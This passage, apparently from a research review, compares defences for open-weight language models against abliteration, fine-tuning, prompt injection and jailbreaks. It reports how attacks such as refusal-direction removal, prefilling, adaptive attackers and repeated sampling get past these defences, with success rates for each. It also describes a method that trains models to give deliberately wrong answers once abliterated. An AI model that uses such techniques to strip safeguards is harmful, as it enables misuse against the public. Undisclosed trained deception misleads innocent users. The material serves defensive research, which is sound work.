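Most of the attacks in this comparison used prompts from the same public collections as INSEP's training, which could have favoured the defence. The team checked this on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts from another collection, and harm was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. An attacker that searched more widely for the direction did better, with worst-case harm of 0.328 on the same model, against 0.795 with no defence. Training INSEP with that search in mind lowered the worst-case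 harm to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues say their method makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

### Wrong answers after a successful attack

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that an attacker can remove refusal. The defence trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has abliterated it. The geography models of Proud and Fram worked on the same principle, naming a wrong place when someone removed their refusals.

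The training alternates between two states of the same weights. In one state, the software simulates abliteration while the model runs, and in the other it leaves the model alone. The loss for the first stage is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{attacked}}(\text{decoy}) \;-\; \log p_{\text{released}}(\text{refusal}) \;+\; 2\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term makes a false answer likely under the simulated attack. The second term keeps the released model refusing, and the last penalises changes to its output on harmless prompts. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

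An experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that including the simulated attack in training makes the behaviour depend on abliteration. Russinovich trained the model to write a meaningless marker in response to certain prompts. When the training included the simulated attack, the marker appeared in 0.55% of the released model's replies and in 99.98% of replies after a real attack. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before the attack and 0.14% after it.

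The main test covered eight models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, and seven met the targets set in advance. A judge model rated 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to new hazardous requests as containing an error that would make the procedure fail. The figure was 89.9% for Qwen3-14B and 18.6% for an abliterated copy without the defence. GPT-OSS-20B already made such errors in 45.2% of its answers without the defence, so the defence raised its error rate less.

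A high error rate does not always stop an attacker from working out the right answer. With repeated sampling, an attacker recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure comes from only 24 requests, but the gap is wide enough to show that the protection differs greatly between models. Fine-tuning on outside data also weakened the defence on Qwen3-14B. The share of flawed answers fell from 83.4% to 29.5%, and the share of critical details that the answers got right rose from 16.3% to 38.0%, still below the undefended model's 52.6%.

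Attack success rates can't measure this defence, because a judge that checks only for compliance would count almost every reply from the attacked model as a success. Russinovich also trained attacked copies of Qwen3-14B with a reward for compliance. More than half of their answers were still flawed, because false answers earn that reward too.

Deliberately wrong answers can be more dangerous than correct ones. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from undefended models. People may also use an abliterated copy for innocent reasons without knowing that its developer trained it to deceive. The defence also affected the released version of GPT-OSS-20B, which gave wrong values for ordinary laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often. Russinovich therefore treats disclosure as a requirement and says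 how to make false answers safe is still an unsolved problem.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An adaptive test can reverse the ranking of two defences. Shah and colleagues compared two ways of teaching reasoning models to ignore a disguise or distraction in a prompt. Activation consistency training makes the activations for an altered prompt match those for the plain version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l,t} \big\lVert h^{(l)}_t(\text{altered}) - h^{(l)}_t(\text{plain}) \big\rVert^2$$

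The sum runs over every layer $l$ and the about six template tokens $t$ that both prompts share just before the reply. The alternative is to train the model to produce the same output for both prompts.

One of the tests concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the text a model is processing. On a fixed set of injections, GPT-OSS-20B followed 4.4% after output training and 29.6% after activation training. Activation training did better against an adaptive attacker trained on each defended model, which succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after output training. On Gemma 4 E4B, neither defence held up against the adaptive attacker.

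Activation training did better against jailbreaks. The adaptive attacker succeeded nearly every time on all five undefended models, but almost never on three of them after the training. These results cover only reworded requests. Someone with the weights can undo much of the training by changing the activations, as Shah and colleagues themselves found on Qwen3-8B.

Most defences against abliteration have faced much weaker tests. Brugere and colleagues' survey found that the original evaluation of each earlier defence included at most one abliteration attack. It also found that researchers had usually demonstrated new attacks on undefended models, so a defence and an attack from the same year had typically not been tested against each other. The INSEP comparison omits DDO because DDO appeared after the experiments had finished.

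### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the largest gap in these results. After fine-tuning, all the harm scores were within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727 (last column of the INSEP table), and four of the seven defences did worse than no defence. INSEP scored 0.717, a negligible improvement. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main comparison because it is a separate threat and because it did not distinguish between the defences. Both reasons are fair for a study of abliteration, but the defences' weakness against fine-tuning is a serious limitation for someone deciding whether to release a model.

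DDO's threat model also excludes gradient-based fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who uncensor models use ready-made abliteration tools and do no training. DDO may well stop many of them, but it gives no reason to expect protection from someone willing to run a short training job, who could then publish the resulting model for everyone else.

Other defences aim at fine-tuning directly. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM arranges the weights so that learning harmful answers damages the model's general ability, which it does by pushing two gradients in opposite directions:

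$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

If this cosine is close to −1, a training step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes harmless ones less likely. Abliteration involves no such step, so it does not trigger the defence. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested both defences on Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench requests. Abliteration raised the success rate from 0% to 96% for SEAM and from 4% to 62% for TAR.

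These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 edits worked, which favours the attacker. Against SEAM on BeaverTails, the full search succeeded on 73% of requests, while one edit chosen at random succeeded on 4%. But one edit chosen using separate validation requests succeeded on 58%, so a single well-chosen edit achieves most of the full search's success.

TAR's relative success may be partly due to damage to the model. In the BeaverTails test, TAR held abliteration to a 26% success rate, but the model's MMLU accuracy had dropped from 68.0% to 47.4%. Another experiment in the same study trained the defences differently, and there abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR.

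That experiment also tested combinations of defences.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART did not protect against fine-tuning, and TAR protected only slightly against abliteration. Combining them reduced the success of both attacks, so defences of different kinds can complement each other. An attacker who could choose between fine-tuning and abliteration would still succeed on at least two-thirds of the requests.

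### What a hosted service can add

Besides the filters and monitoring that an open release loses, Brugere and colleagues list rate limits among the protections available to a hosted model.

These protections matter most against attacks that defences in the weights do not reliably stop. On Llama-3-8B, DDO only lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request until it works, from 55.1% to 37.5%. Muhamed and colleagues recommend a separate input classifier for such cases. A service can run that classifier on every request. It can also forbid users from writing the start of the model's reply, which rules out prefilling, and limit how many answers one account can collect, which makes repeated sampling harder. Zou and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers can get around filters, but on a service the attacker has to get past both the filter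 and the model.

When a defence fails, as circuit breakers did a month after their publication, a service can also replace the model, but a developer cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep trying new methods on those copies.

A developer also cannot repair an earlier release by publishing a hardened version, because the original remains available. DDO assumes that the attacker has no copy of the unedited model, and Russinovich says that Fool's Gold is useless if the original is public. The models in these studies, such as Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all have public originals, so they serve only as stand-ins for future releases. For a new model, the hardened version would have to be the first that anyone outside the company could download.
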